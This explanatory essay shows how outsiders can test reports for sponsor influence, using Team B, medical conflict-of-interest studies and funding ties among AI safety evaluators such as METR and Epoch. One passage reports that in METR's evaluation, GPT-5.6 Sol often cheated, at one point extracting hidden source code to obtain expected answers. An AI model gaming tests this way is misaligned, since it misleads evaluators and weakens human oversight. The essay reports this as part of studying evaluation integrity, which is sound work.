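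Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, who later ran the American arms control agency, complaining that the panel consisted "entirely of individuals who made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". Warnke may not have been impartial himself, since Nitze, a panel member, had testified against his appointment. A defence of Team B on SourceWatch's *Team B Strategic Initiatives Panel* replies that the CIA approved every member and that the exercise was meant to be competitive. This defence is partly reasonable, because people asked to argue against the official view do not need to be balanced. But readers should then treat their report as an argument for one side and give little weight to its authors' agreement.

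The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that American analysts had wrongly assumed these leaders thought about deterrence as Americans did. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who later wrote a history of the episode, put the real number at 235. The panel also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, reasoning that would never let a lack of evidence count against the threat.

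The official estimates had problems too, such as understating in the 1960s how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a review in the CIA's archives, agreed that analysts had made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking, but found that Team B's report lacked documentation and that its charge of consistent underestimation was "far too simplistic". The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that reprinted extracts in *From the Archives* (2025), still defends some of Team B's criticisms, such as that analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation.

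However, Team B was wrong to push for higher estimates of the pace of the build-up. A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had already overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

### Shared evidence or shared bias

People who agree tend to seek one another out, so a cluster of like-minded experts may share good evidence, a bias, or both. Doctors who correctly think smoking causes cancer also train together, write papers together and recommend one another for panels.

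A reader still has to decide how much weight to give agreement among experts. Suppose ten researchers estimate the share of scooter journeys that replace a car journey, and each is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, many cancel out, and the average of the ten estimates is typically wrong by about 3 points. If the errors of every pair of researchers have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points.

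A group of n experts whose errors have a correlation of r is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8, and a hundred are worth just under two. The correlation is between their errors, not their opinions. Ten researchers who each counted traffic in a different city and got the same answer provide much stronger evidence than ten who all relied on one count, even an excellent one.

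Knowing whether the tie or the opinion came first helps to show whether the tie shaped the opinion. If two economists held the same views before they met, their friendship did not cause the agreement. Researchers could follow economists for decades to see whether their views converged after they began to write together, and whether new recruits moved towards their department's opinion or already shared it when they joined.

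The Bundesbank's researchers chose to work there and may have been doubtful about QE when they arrived. Ties that people did not choose would show more clearly whether ties influence conclusions. For example, if a central bank moved economists between departments at random and their estimates shifted towards those of their new managers, their earlier beliefs could not explain the change.

Another test is to give the same evidence to people with different teachers, employers and friends. If they reach the same conclusion separately, the evidence is probably the reason. Team B was not such a test, because the organisers set one group with a shared outlook against another. The disagreement showed that the intelligence could be interpreted in more than one way, but not which interpretation was better. It would have been more informative to have several analysts with differing views work separately.

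Experts' responses to contrary evidence can also help distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about what causes the problem, whereas an interest group would stay in the debate.

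## How can an outsider test a report for influence?

An outsider can seldom prove that a sponsor or personal tie changed a report's conclusion, but some checks can make that explanation more or less likely. Suppose a think tank concludes that 40% of electric scooter journeys replace a car journey, and a city councillor has to decide how far to trust that figure. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and she may not need them all.

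### List the ties

An outsider can start by finding out who paid for the report, then list the employers, shareholdings and recent jobs of everyone who wrote or reviewed it. Reviewers matter because a former scooter executive who reviews a report on scooters may let through a claim that someone else would question.

Authors' disclosures are often not enough. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2013) examined 45 Danish guidelines, only one of which included a conflict-of-interest statement. Of the 254 authors, 135 (53%) had a conflict, and the statement covered three of them. An organisation's official policy doesn't prove that its committees are independent either. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) found 41 medical organisations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free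 of conflicts. Of these, 25 had produced a guideline for which most committee members disclosed ties to industry.

Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, studied 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. When authors declared no conflict of interest or said nothing, the team searched their CVs, their disclosures in other articles and the declarations held by the European food safety regulator. They found undisclosed ties to the food industry in 13 of the reviews. A councillor could run a similar check using CVs and company registers.

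A search like this can mislead if people look harder at authors they already distrust, because they will find more ties among them. Authors on all sides should get the same search. If half the experts in a field have ties to industry, as in the Danish guidelines, a tie does little to distinguish one author from another. Weak ties can also lead to guilt by association. An author who once spoke at a conference sponsored by the scooter company has a tie to it, but that probably wouldn't change her estimate.

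The councillor should also note how good her information is, because finding no ties means little after a five-minute search. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes a method in which medical reviewers judge separately whether a trial's funders or researchers give cause for "notable concern" and whether there was enough information to tell. Reviewers can then repeat their analysis without the trials that raised concern.

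### Decide in advance which conclusion suits each interest

The next step is to write down which conclusion each interest favours before reading the report's own. Just labelling a report "industry-funded" can hide how its conclusions match particular interests.

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, studied 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol drug, with another drug. Industry-funded trials were not clearly more favourable to the drug under test than other trials. But many companies make statins, and each wants results that favour its own drug. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, those funded by the maker of the test drug were far more likely to favour it. The odds ratio was 20 for favourable results (confidence interval 4.4 to 93) and 35 for favourable conclusions (7.1 to 168).

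An outsider who works out a sponsor's interest after seeing a report's conclusions risks choosing an interest that fits them. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, expected that industry money might make statins look better in animal studies. Instead, the average benefit was smaller in studies with industry funding (0.73 standard deviations) than in those without (1.99). They suggested that companies might gain from underestimating a drug's benefit in animals, because they would then waste less money on human trials of drugs that fail. That could be true, but if the industry-funded studies had shown the larger benefit, it would have been put down to the companies' interest in making their drugs look good. Because the sponsor's interest could explain either result,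 the one they found isn't evidence that it influenced the studies.

The same animal studies show why it helps to specify whether results or conclusions are being compared. Industry-funded studies reported smaller benefits than studies with other funding, but their conclusions favoured the statin more often (18 of 19 studies, compared with 21 of 28).

The councillor also has to decide what counts as favourable. Mandrioli's team classed a review as favourable to sweetened drinks if it called the evidence inconclusive. This makes sense because doubt helps a company whose product may cause weight gain, but it puts cautious reviews in the same category as enthusiastic ones. If the councillor cannot tell what a sponsor wanted, she should write "unclear" and leave that sponsor out of the comparison.

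### Compare with authors who lack the tie

The councillor can now look for reports on the same question by people without the tie. Comparing the two groups of reports may show a pattern, but only if there are enough reports and they are otherwise similar.

The sweetener reviews show how much a single review can change a ratio based on small numbers. Three of the four reviews funded by sweetener companies reported favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding, a relative risk of 17.25 (confidence interval 2.34 to 127). If one more of the 23 had been favourable, the ratio would have halved to about 8.6. The reviews' conclusions add some support for a link with funding, since all four paid for by sweetener companies were favourable and all four paid for by the competing sugar or water industry were unfavourable.

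The councillor will probably have even fewer reports, and with so few, a pattern that looks damning can arise by chance. Suppose all three sponsored reports favour scooters and only one of three others does. If four of the six reports were going to favour scooters anyway, all three sponsored ones would be among those four by chance one time in five.

Confounding is a problem even with hundreds of reports. A scooter company may pay for studies of crowded city centres, where few people drive, while a transport ministry studies suburbs. The councillor should therefore compare reports that cover the same kind of place and the same years, and that define a replaced journey in the same way. Comparing an author's work before and after a tie began is better still, because the comparison then includes the author's earlier opinions. One study of American non-profits did this with donations.

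The person who classifies the conclusions can also introduce bias. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, randomly assigned hospital clinicians to read a description of a fictional antidepressant study that either mentioned conflicts of interest or did not. Clinicians who read about the conflicts rated the study's credibility about 31% lower and were less likely to recommend the drug. Their distrust may be reasonable, but someone with the same distrust who is sorting reports could classify an ambiguous conclusion as biased because of who paid for it, then count that classification as evidence that the funding influenced the report.

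One remedy is to hide the sponsor from the reader. In the statin study, one of the two people who classified the trials did not know who had funded them. Their classifications agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The councillor could ask a colleague to remove the names, logos and acknowledgements from reports before she reads them.

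*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* (Elliott, 2014) examines a proposal to go further and judge the credibility of research without considering its funding. That would avoid the bias that Lacasse and Leo found, but it works only if the flaws are visible in the text, and in drug trials, as described earlier, they often are not.

### Look for missing questions and evidence

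Before reading the scooter report, the councillor could list the questions she would expect a good one to answer, such as how many riders would otherwise have walked or taken the bus, how many end up in hospital, and what happens to the scooters after a year. If the report covers only car journeys, she has found a gap, though the contract may have been limited to that topic.

To test how a report uses evidence, an outsider can search for studies herself and see which ones the report cites. Suppose she finds 30, half of which put the share of replaced car journeys above 25% and half below. If the report cites 12 of the high estimates and only three of the low ones, the authors should be able to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as that most of the low estimates came from tiny surveys. She should then check whether they also left out tiny surveys with high estimates.

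The choice of comparison also matters. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* (2013) lists the comparison drug, the dose and the timing among the ways industry can influence a drug trial's outcome. Scooter studies involve similar choices, since a count in July will include more riders than one in January.

This check requires someone who knows the subject, and it cannot reveal evidence that never became public. In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper on the painkiller Vioxx by authors with financial ties to its manufacturer, Merck. According to *The New Republic*, the journal's editors said in 2005 that the authors had wrongly left out data on three Vioxx patients who had heart attacks. A careful reader would have had little chance of noticing the omission.

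Every report omits something, and readers notice omissions more easily when they dislike the conclusion. The councillor could guard against this by doing the same check on a report she agrees with.

### Redo the key results

Many results depend on a choice that a reasonable analyst could have made differently. If the data are available, an outsider can rerun the analysis with the other choices and see whether the conclusion holds.

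METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a clear example in June 2026. It was trying to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

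| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

There is a case for more than one of these figures, because copying the answer doesn't show whether a model can do the task. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it already had a rule before it saw the results. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A reader who saw only one of them would not know that the scoring rule could change it more than twentyfold.

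OpenAI's preferred figure is not obvious, because a long time horizon makes a model look impressive while a short one makes it look less dangerous. Anyone claiming that OpenAI influenced the number would need to have decided beforehand whether the company would want it higher or lower.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model did not reach "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach "High", the lower level. METR's judgement is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it.

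A result that changes on reanalysis is not in itself a sign of influence. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports on a project in which 457 researchers reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. The conclusions held up better. The reanalyses reached the same conclusion in 74% of cases, found no effect or were inconclusive in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. The new estimates also tended to be smaller than the originals, so an outsider who reanalyses a sponsored study may well get a smaller effect even if the sponsor had no influence.

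An outsider can learn more by checking where the published figure falls among the results of other reasonable methods. If 20 defensible ways of analysing the scooter data give results from 10% to 42%, and most give about 25%, a published figure of 40% needs an explanation. The authors may have one, especially if they chose their method before they saw the data. One high figure could also be luck, so several reports that all err in the sponsor's favour would be stronger evidence of influence.

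Tests for bias also depend on analytic choices. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used an experiment in which 71 teams received the same data and estimated whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. Team members had stated their views on immigration beforehand. Teams in favour of immigration tended to estimate more positive effects than teams against it, but the difference between their average estimates was small (0.014 and −0.019). It grew to 0.085 and became statistically significant only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines and other characteristics.

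Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, object that the way the study coded disciplines effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the finding. When they restored these teams, the effect was no longer significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they also tried 84 versions of the analysis, and 81 showed no significant effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny making a coding error and say they acknowledged their small sample from the start. Whoever is right about the coding, a finding that can lose significance when four teams are restored is weak evidence of bias.

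A reader of the blog post also objected that some people favour immigration because they expect it to reduce support for social programmes. If so, the study may be wrong about which answer some researchers preferred.

### Check past forecasts

An outsider can compare an author's past forecasts with what happened, provided the forecasts gave a number and a date. Team B's estimate of Soviet bombers turned out to be about twice the real figure, and people could establish that only because the panel had given both.

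The councillor should look at the direction of the errors as well as their size. Suppose a consultancy has made six forecasts of scooter use for rental companies, and all six were too high. If each forecast had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of this would be one in 64. That looks suspicious, but about one in every 64 honest consultancies would have such a record by chance. The errors may also share a cause, such as a wet summer that kept riders at home in every city. If forecasters without ties to rental companies overestimated use by as much, the money probably does not explain the errors.

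Even if an expert's reports consistently favor scooters, an outsider can't tell from that alone where the bias comes from, because some people simply like scooters. An expert who has been fair on one question may still be biased on another.

### Seek drafts, contracts and correspondence

Contracts, drafts and emails can provide the most direct evidence. A contract shows whether the sponsor could edit or block the report, and successive drafts show what changed. If the estimate fell from 40% to 25% after the scooter company commented, the company evidently did not get its way. If it rose, the emails may show whether the company had pointed out a real mistake.

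Outsiders can ask the authors for their contract with the sponsor, make a freedom of information request if a public body is involved, or rely on lawsuits and leaks. Most will get nothing. A refusal is weak evidence of influence, since contracts often contain ordinary commercial secrets.

METR published some of the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would review the post for confidential information, not for its conclusions about risk, and that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,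 carried a similar notice.

These terms gave OpenAI an opportunity to influence the post, but that does not prove that it did. METR's account is evidence that OpenAI did not influence the post, although outsiders cannot compare the drafts to check this.

Leaked documents can mislead because somebody chose which ones to leak. Emails that show no pressure from the sponsor are weak evidence of independence if the sponsor picked authors who already agreed with it.

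### How much to discount a sponsored verdict

After these checks, the councillor may still have to decide how much weight to give a sponsored report. A calculation with made-up figures shows how to think about it.

Suppose reviewers assess 100 safe products and 100 unsafe ones. An independent reviewer rates 90 of the safe products and 30 of the unsafe ones as safe. A sponsored reviewer rates 95 of the safe products and 60 of the unsafe ones as safe.

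| | Independent reviewer | Sponsored reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products called "safe" | 90 | 95 |
| Unsafe products called "safe" | 30 | 60 |
| Chance that a product called "safe" is safe | 90 / 120 = 75% | 95 / 155 = 61% |
| Safe products called "unsafe" | 10 | 5 |
| Unsafe products called "unsafe" | 70 | 40 |
| Chance that a product called "unsafe" is unsafe | 70 / 80 = 87.5% | 40 / 45 = 89% |

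Before hearing from anyone, the councillor should think a product is as likely to be safe as not. A verdict of "safe" from an independent reviewer raises her belief in its safety to 75%. The same verdict from a sponsored reviewer raises it only to 61%, but it would be a mistake to ignore it. Two sponsored reviewers who both said "safe" would bring her to about 71%, provided that their errors were unrelated, which is doubtful if they have the same sponsor.

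Real figures are hard to find because they require knowing which products were safe. Passive smoking provides half of what is needed, the rate at which reviews call something harmful harmless. That was the conclusion of 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco ties, compared with 13% of the others. Nobody knows how often the tobacco-affiliated authors would have called a harmless substance harmless, but the rate cannot exceed 100%. If a reader had thought passive smoking equally likely to be harmful or harmless, their verdict could therefore have justified at most a 52% belief that it was harmless. The same verdict from the other authors could have justified up to 88%.

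In the made-up example, an "unsafe" verdict is slightly stronger evidence when it comes from the sponsored reviewer than from the independent one. The sponsored reviewer's verdict is a statement against interest, a conclusion that would hurt its author or sponsor if believed. The sponsored reviewer's bias makes them miss dangers but also raise fewer false alarms. When they call a product unsafe, the sponsor's influence cannot explain it, so the evidence probably does.

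This holds as long as the bias reduces false alarms by at least the same proportion as justified ones. If the sponsored reviewer had wrongly condemned eight safe products instead of five, an "unsafe" verdict would raise the probability that a product is dangerous to 83%, compared with 87.5% for the independent reviewer. The sponsored reviewer also gives that verdict less often, calling only 45 products in the table unsafe while the independent reviewer calls 80 unsafe.

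A recommendation that goes against the sponsor's interests is a sign of independence only if it would do the sponsor real harm. A scooter company that pays for a report recommending helmets loses little and may gain some trust. If the same report recommended banning scooters from the city centre, a councillor would have good reason to take it seriously.

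## Who pays for research on AI risk, and who moves between the organisations?

Listing the ties behind research on AI risk takes some work, because a few funders support many of the organisations and some of those funders hold shares in an AI lab. The labs pay their own safety researchers. Outside the labs, much of the money comes from a few philanthropists, and governments give smaller sums. Some outside groups also do paid work for labs, while others refuse payment but use the labs' models for free.

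### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, assesses projects and advises donors on which to fund. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article on the field's finances, estimates that this partnership has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of the tracked total. The estimate is shaky, because the article later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011. The later claim can hardly be right, since Coefficient expected to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026 alone.

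Individual organisations' accounts are more reliable. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI, publishes every donation of at least $70,000. Its *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient between June 2022 and October 2026, totalling $47.8 million. That is about 96% of the money from donations with a stated amount. Nearly half of the $47.8 million came from a single grant in October 2026. The 96% figure excludes Epoch's contract income, because the page lists the clients but not the fees.

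Large grants can also make an organisation's income very uneven. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents this as a sign of fragility. It may be, but a grant recorded in one year can pay for several years of work, and Redwood's tax filing gives no reason why the donations stopped. The founder of Coordinal Research, a smaller AI safety project, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." He had a reason to be annoyed, because Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, but he also knew how a refusal affects a project like his.

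The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given about $150 million since 2019, according to the same article. One of its backers is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on how they manage risk. Anthropic consistently comes first, and one of its researchers advises SaferAI on projects that include the scoring method. But SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts are evidence against simple favouritism, but an outsider can't tell from them whether advisers from another lab would have suggested criteria that put Anthropic lower.

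Governments pay for some of the work. Britain's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. Epoch has advised the European office and a British ministry. Public and private money are sometimes combined. The National Science Foundation, an American government agency, ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

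### What evaluators will accept from labs

METR and Epoch have different rules about money from the companies they study. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. Epoch does paid work for labs if it keeps full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Its clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, although the Anthropic job was only a small pilot.

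Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies. It argues that these investments will grow most when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a charity that expects to be busier if AI advances quickly. But it also gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry whose progress it measures, separate from any interest it has through clients.

METR's rule has a large exception for gifts in kind. AI companies normally charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads or writes, but METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. If METR would otherwise have bought $1 million worth of tokens, the gift frees $1 million for salaries, much as a cash donation would, though the tokens may cost the company far less to provide.

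Free tokens probably put less pressure on evaluators than access to unreleased models does. Anyone can buy tokens for a public model, so a donor could replace them, but only OpenAI can let an evaluator examine an unreleased OpenAI model. A rule against taking payment from labs doesn't remove this dependence. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an older statement that labs had provided both computing credits and non-public access for informal tests, and that METR had no formal agreements guaranteeing access.

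METR refuses the labs' money, but the labs still affect its budget because it has to compete with the salaries they pay. Barnes, who founded METR, says it needs to hire people who might otherwise work at the labs, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over funding from an AI lab concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created to test AI models. Such a test is useful only if the models have not seen the answers. Epoch described the problems as new and unpublished, and reported that leading models solved less than 2% of them.

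On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had solved just over 25% of the problems in Epoch's benchmark. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper for supporting the benchmark's creation. Earlier versions had not mentioned this support. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep the funding secret until then.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's funding either. In January 2025 a contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, but according to the post, most of them thought only Epoch would use the work. The contractor argued that people deciding whether to contribute should know if their work might help a company build more capable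 models.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell people, particularly the mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also reports him saying that OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. The two organisations had agreed verbally that OpenAI would not train models on them. OpenAI said it had not used the data to guide o3's development.

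Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch meant to use the holdout set to check OpenAI's claims independently, but was still assembling it when the dispute broke out.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that Epoch's statements about the holdout set were muddled. One staff member had suggested that the set already existed, while another said that the team was still working on it. Romer also pointed out that OpenAI would own these questions too. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Under Epoch's terms, OpenAI would have the holdout questions but not the solutions, which is a weaker safeguard.

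A holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only a large discrepancy. A model that truly solves 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on it. A score of 2% would therefore have been strong evidence that the true rate was below 25%, but a score of 18% would have been only weak evidence.

The sponsor kept its role secret during the weeks when journalists and mathematicians were forming a view of the test. In November 2024 a news article reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. A reader who knew that one company had the answers would have wanted to ask more about that. None of this shows that o3's result was false or that Epoch made the problems easier in order to please its client.

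Epoch kept working with OpenAI, but more openly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, as commissioned by OpenAI. Epoch held back 20 of those problems, a much larger share than the 50 of 300 in the first agreement. Its funding page also lists two FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of which is an audit of the data.

### Politico on Horizon and RAND

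The other long-running dispute is about philanthropists' money in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics it quoted thought the fellows would steer lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that strict licensing of advanced models would benefit the leading labs, with which Open Philanthropy had ties.

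That December, Politico reported that RAND, a large American research organisation, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including the requirement that companies tell the government about their most powerful models. RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows which policies to support. RAND defended its contribution as the sort of technical advice it regularly gives governments. Neither organisation disputed the funding, so the disagreement was about its effects.

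A selection effect is the more plausible explanation in RAND's case. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford and on technology policy in the Biden White House before he joined RAND, so his interest in the subject did not depend on a grant. The grants could still have mattered by paying for more staff to work on it. The fellowships may have had a similar effect. A congressional office with a small budget has good reason to accept a capable adviser whom someone else pays, and an equally capable adviser with different priorities may have no sponsor.

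Open Philanthropy staff have since said that they could not fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy because their donor, Good Ventures, had told them it was not the right funder for such work. They also said that they recommended these projects to other donors, and that promising proposals were scarcer than money. Some people in the field doubted this, arguing that founders may never write a proposal if they know the largest donor is unavailable.

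### Do the groups that warn about AI depend on Anthropic's allies?

In September 2026 the criticism turned to Anthropic. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them. Two days later Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack writer, published a long post calling for a Congressional investigation. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post had drawn nearly five million views, but said it had not checked whether the post's claims were true.

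Bass argues that the evaluator METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" through its funder, Good Ventures. By Bass's account, Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, and these have risen sharply and now make up most of its portfolio. Bass reasons that harming Anthropic would therefore threaten METR's funding. Good Ventures also supports groups that publicise the dangers of AI, which Bass says creates demand for evaluators like METR.

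Moskovitz said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth at most $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Bass presents this upper limit as a minimum.

His claim about the portfolio looks doubtful too. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. If the filing valued the shares at $500 million, Forbes' earlier estimate, or left them out, then revaluing them at $7.7 billion would make them about 44% of the total, assuming the other assets kept their value. Even at 44%, the foundation would have much less to give away if Anthropic failed.

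The link from the foundation to METR is the weakest part of the argument. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found a grant of about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy to METR's predecessor in 2022, and says that METR has since deliberately diversified its funding. METR's largest early grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Protos doubles this to $142 million a year, which assumes that donors will keep making commitments at the same rate.

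METR's list is incomplete, however, and includes pooled funds, which combine money from many donors. It also includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. METR therefore has a documented link to an Anthropic investor, though not the one Bass named. Its ban on donations covers lab employees but does not mention shareholders.

Epoch gets almost all its listed donations from Coefficient, so dependence on Coefficient is much easier to show at Epoch than at METR, the organisation Bass accused.

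The claims about journalism have better support. Coefficient's records show $3.7 million in grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and funds reporters. Tarbell says that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but that donors have no control over its reporting. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) notes that Tarbell has placed fellows at the *Guardian* and *Fast Company*, and reasonably argues that readers should know who is financing coverage of the industry. To show that the money affected the coverage, someone would have to compare the fellows' articles with those of similar reporters.

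Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), in the *Washington Examiner*, made much the same accusation. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) instead attacked METR for its work with RAND, which it says gets more than half its funding from the American government. Philanthropists paid for the joint project that METR has described, and dependence on federal money would in any case not make an evaluator loyal to Anthropic.

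Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, replied that the Anthropic shares had not gone to Coefficient itself. This is correct, since Good Ventures, which holds them, is a separate legal entity. But Good Ventures is the main client Coefficient advises, so Coefficient still has some reason to care what the shares are worth.

It is also unclear which conclusion this interest would favour. Bass says that dependent groups exaggerate the danger of AI and that METR will go easy on Anthropic. Both could be true if the groups' message were that AI is dangerous but Anthropic is careful. But if a critic counts every alarming report as marketing and every reassuring one as a favour, the theory can't be tested. Whether such ties alter conclusions is a separate question.

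### Shared homes, offices and careers

Some of the closest ties involve no grant. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants. It also found no safeguard against such influence, though an outsider could probably not confirm that there is none.

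Coefficient has had a conflict-of-interest policy for years. In a public summary of the policy, published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it acknowledged that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants. It argued that these ties could provide useful information as well as create conflicts.

METR similarly acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts people from the labs. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) praises METR for its candour but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the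 same standard.

The comparison is useful, but accountancy has many thousands of qualified people to choose from, while few people know how to test the most advanced AI models. Many of those few learned at a lab or at another organisation in the same circle. METR's staff list includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI at Open Philanthropy, and Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI economist. Past employment can make someone sympathetic to an old employer or unusually well informed about its faults, and it is unclear from Cunningham's career alone which applies to him.

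People also move from government to the labs. Wilcox lists Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra among the former Biden administration officials whom Anthropic has hired. Kelly had run the US AI Safety Institute, which worked with the labs to test their models. An official who hopes for such a job might be reluctant to annoy a possible employer, but a company might equally want to hire the official who asked the hardest questions.

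These ties may soon involve much more money. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates this at $37.8 billion, based on reported ownership stakes. The co-founders have not named any recipients. METR's rule would prevent it from accepting their donations while they work at Anthropic, but Epoch's published criteria contain no such ban. If a large part of the money went to AI safety, groups that refused it would have to compete for staff with groups that accepted it.

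### Industry's share of research, and its control of data

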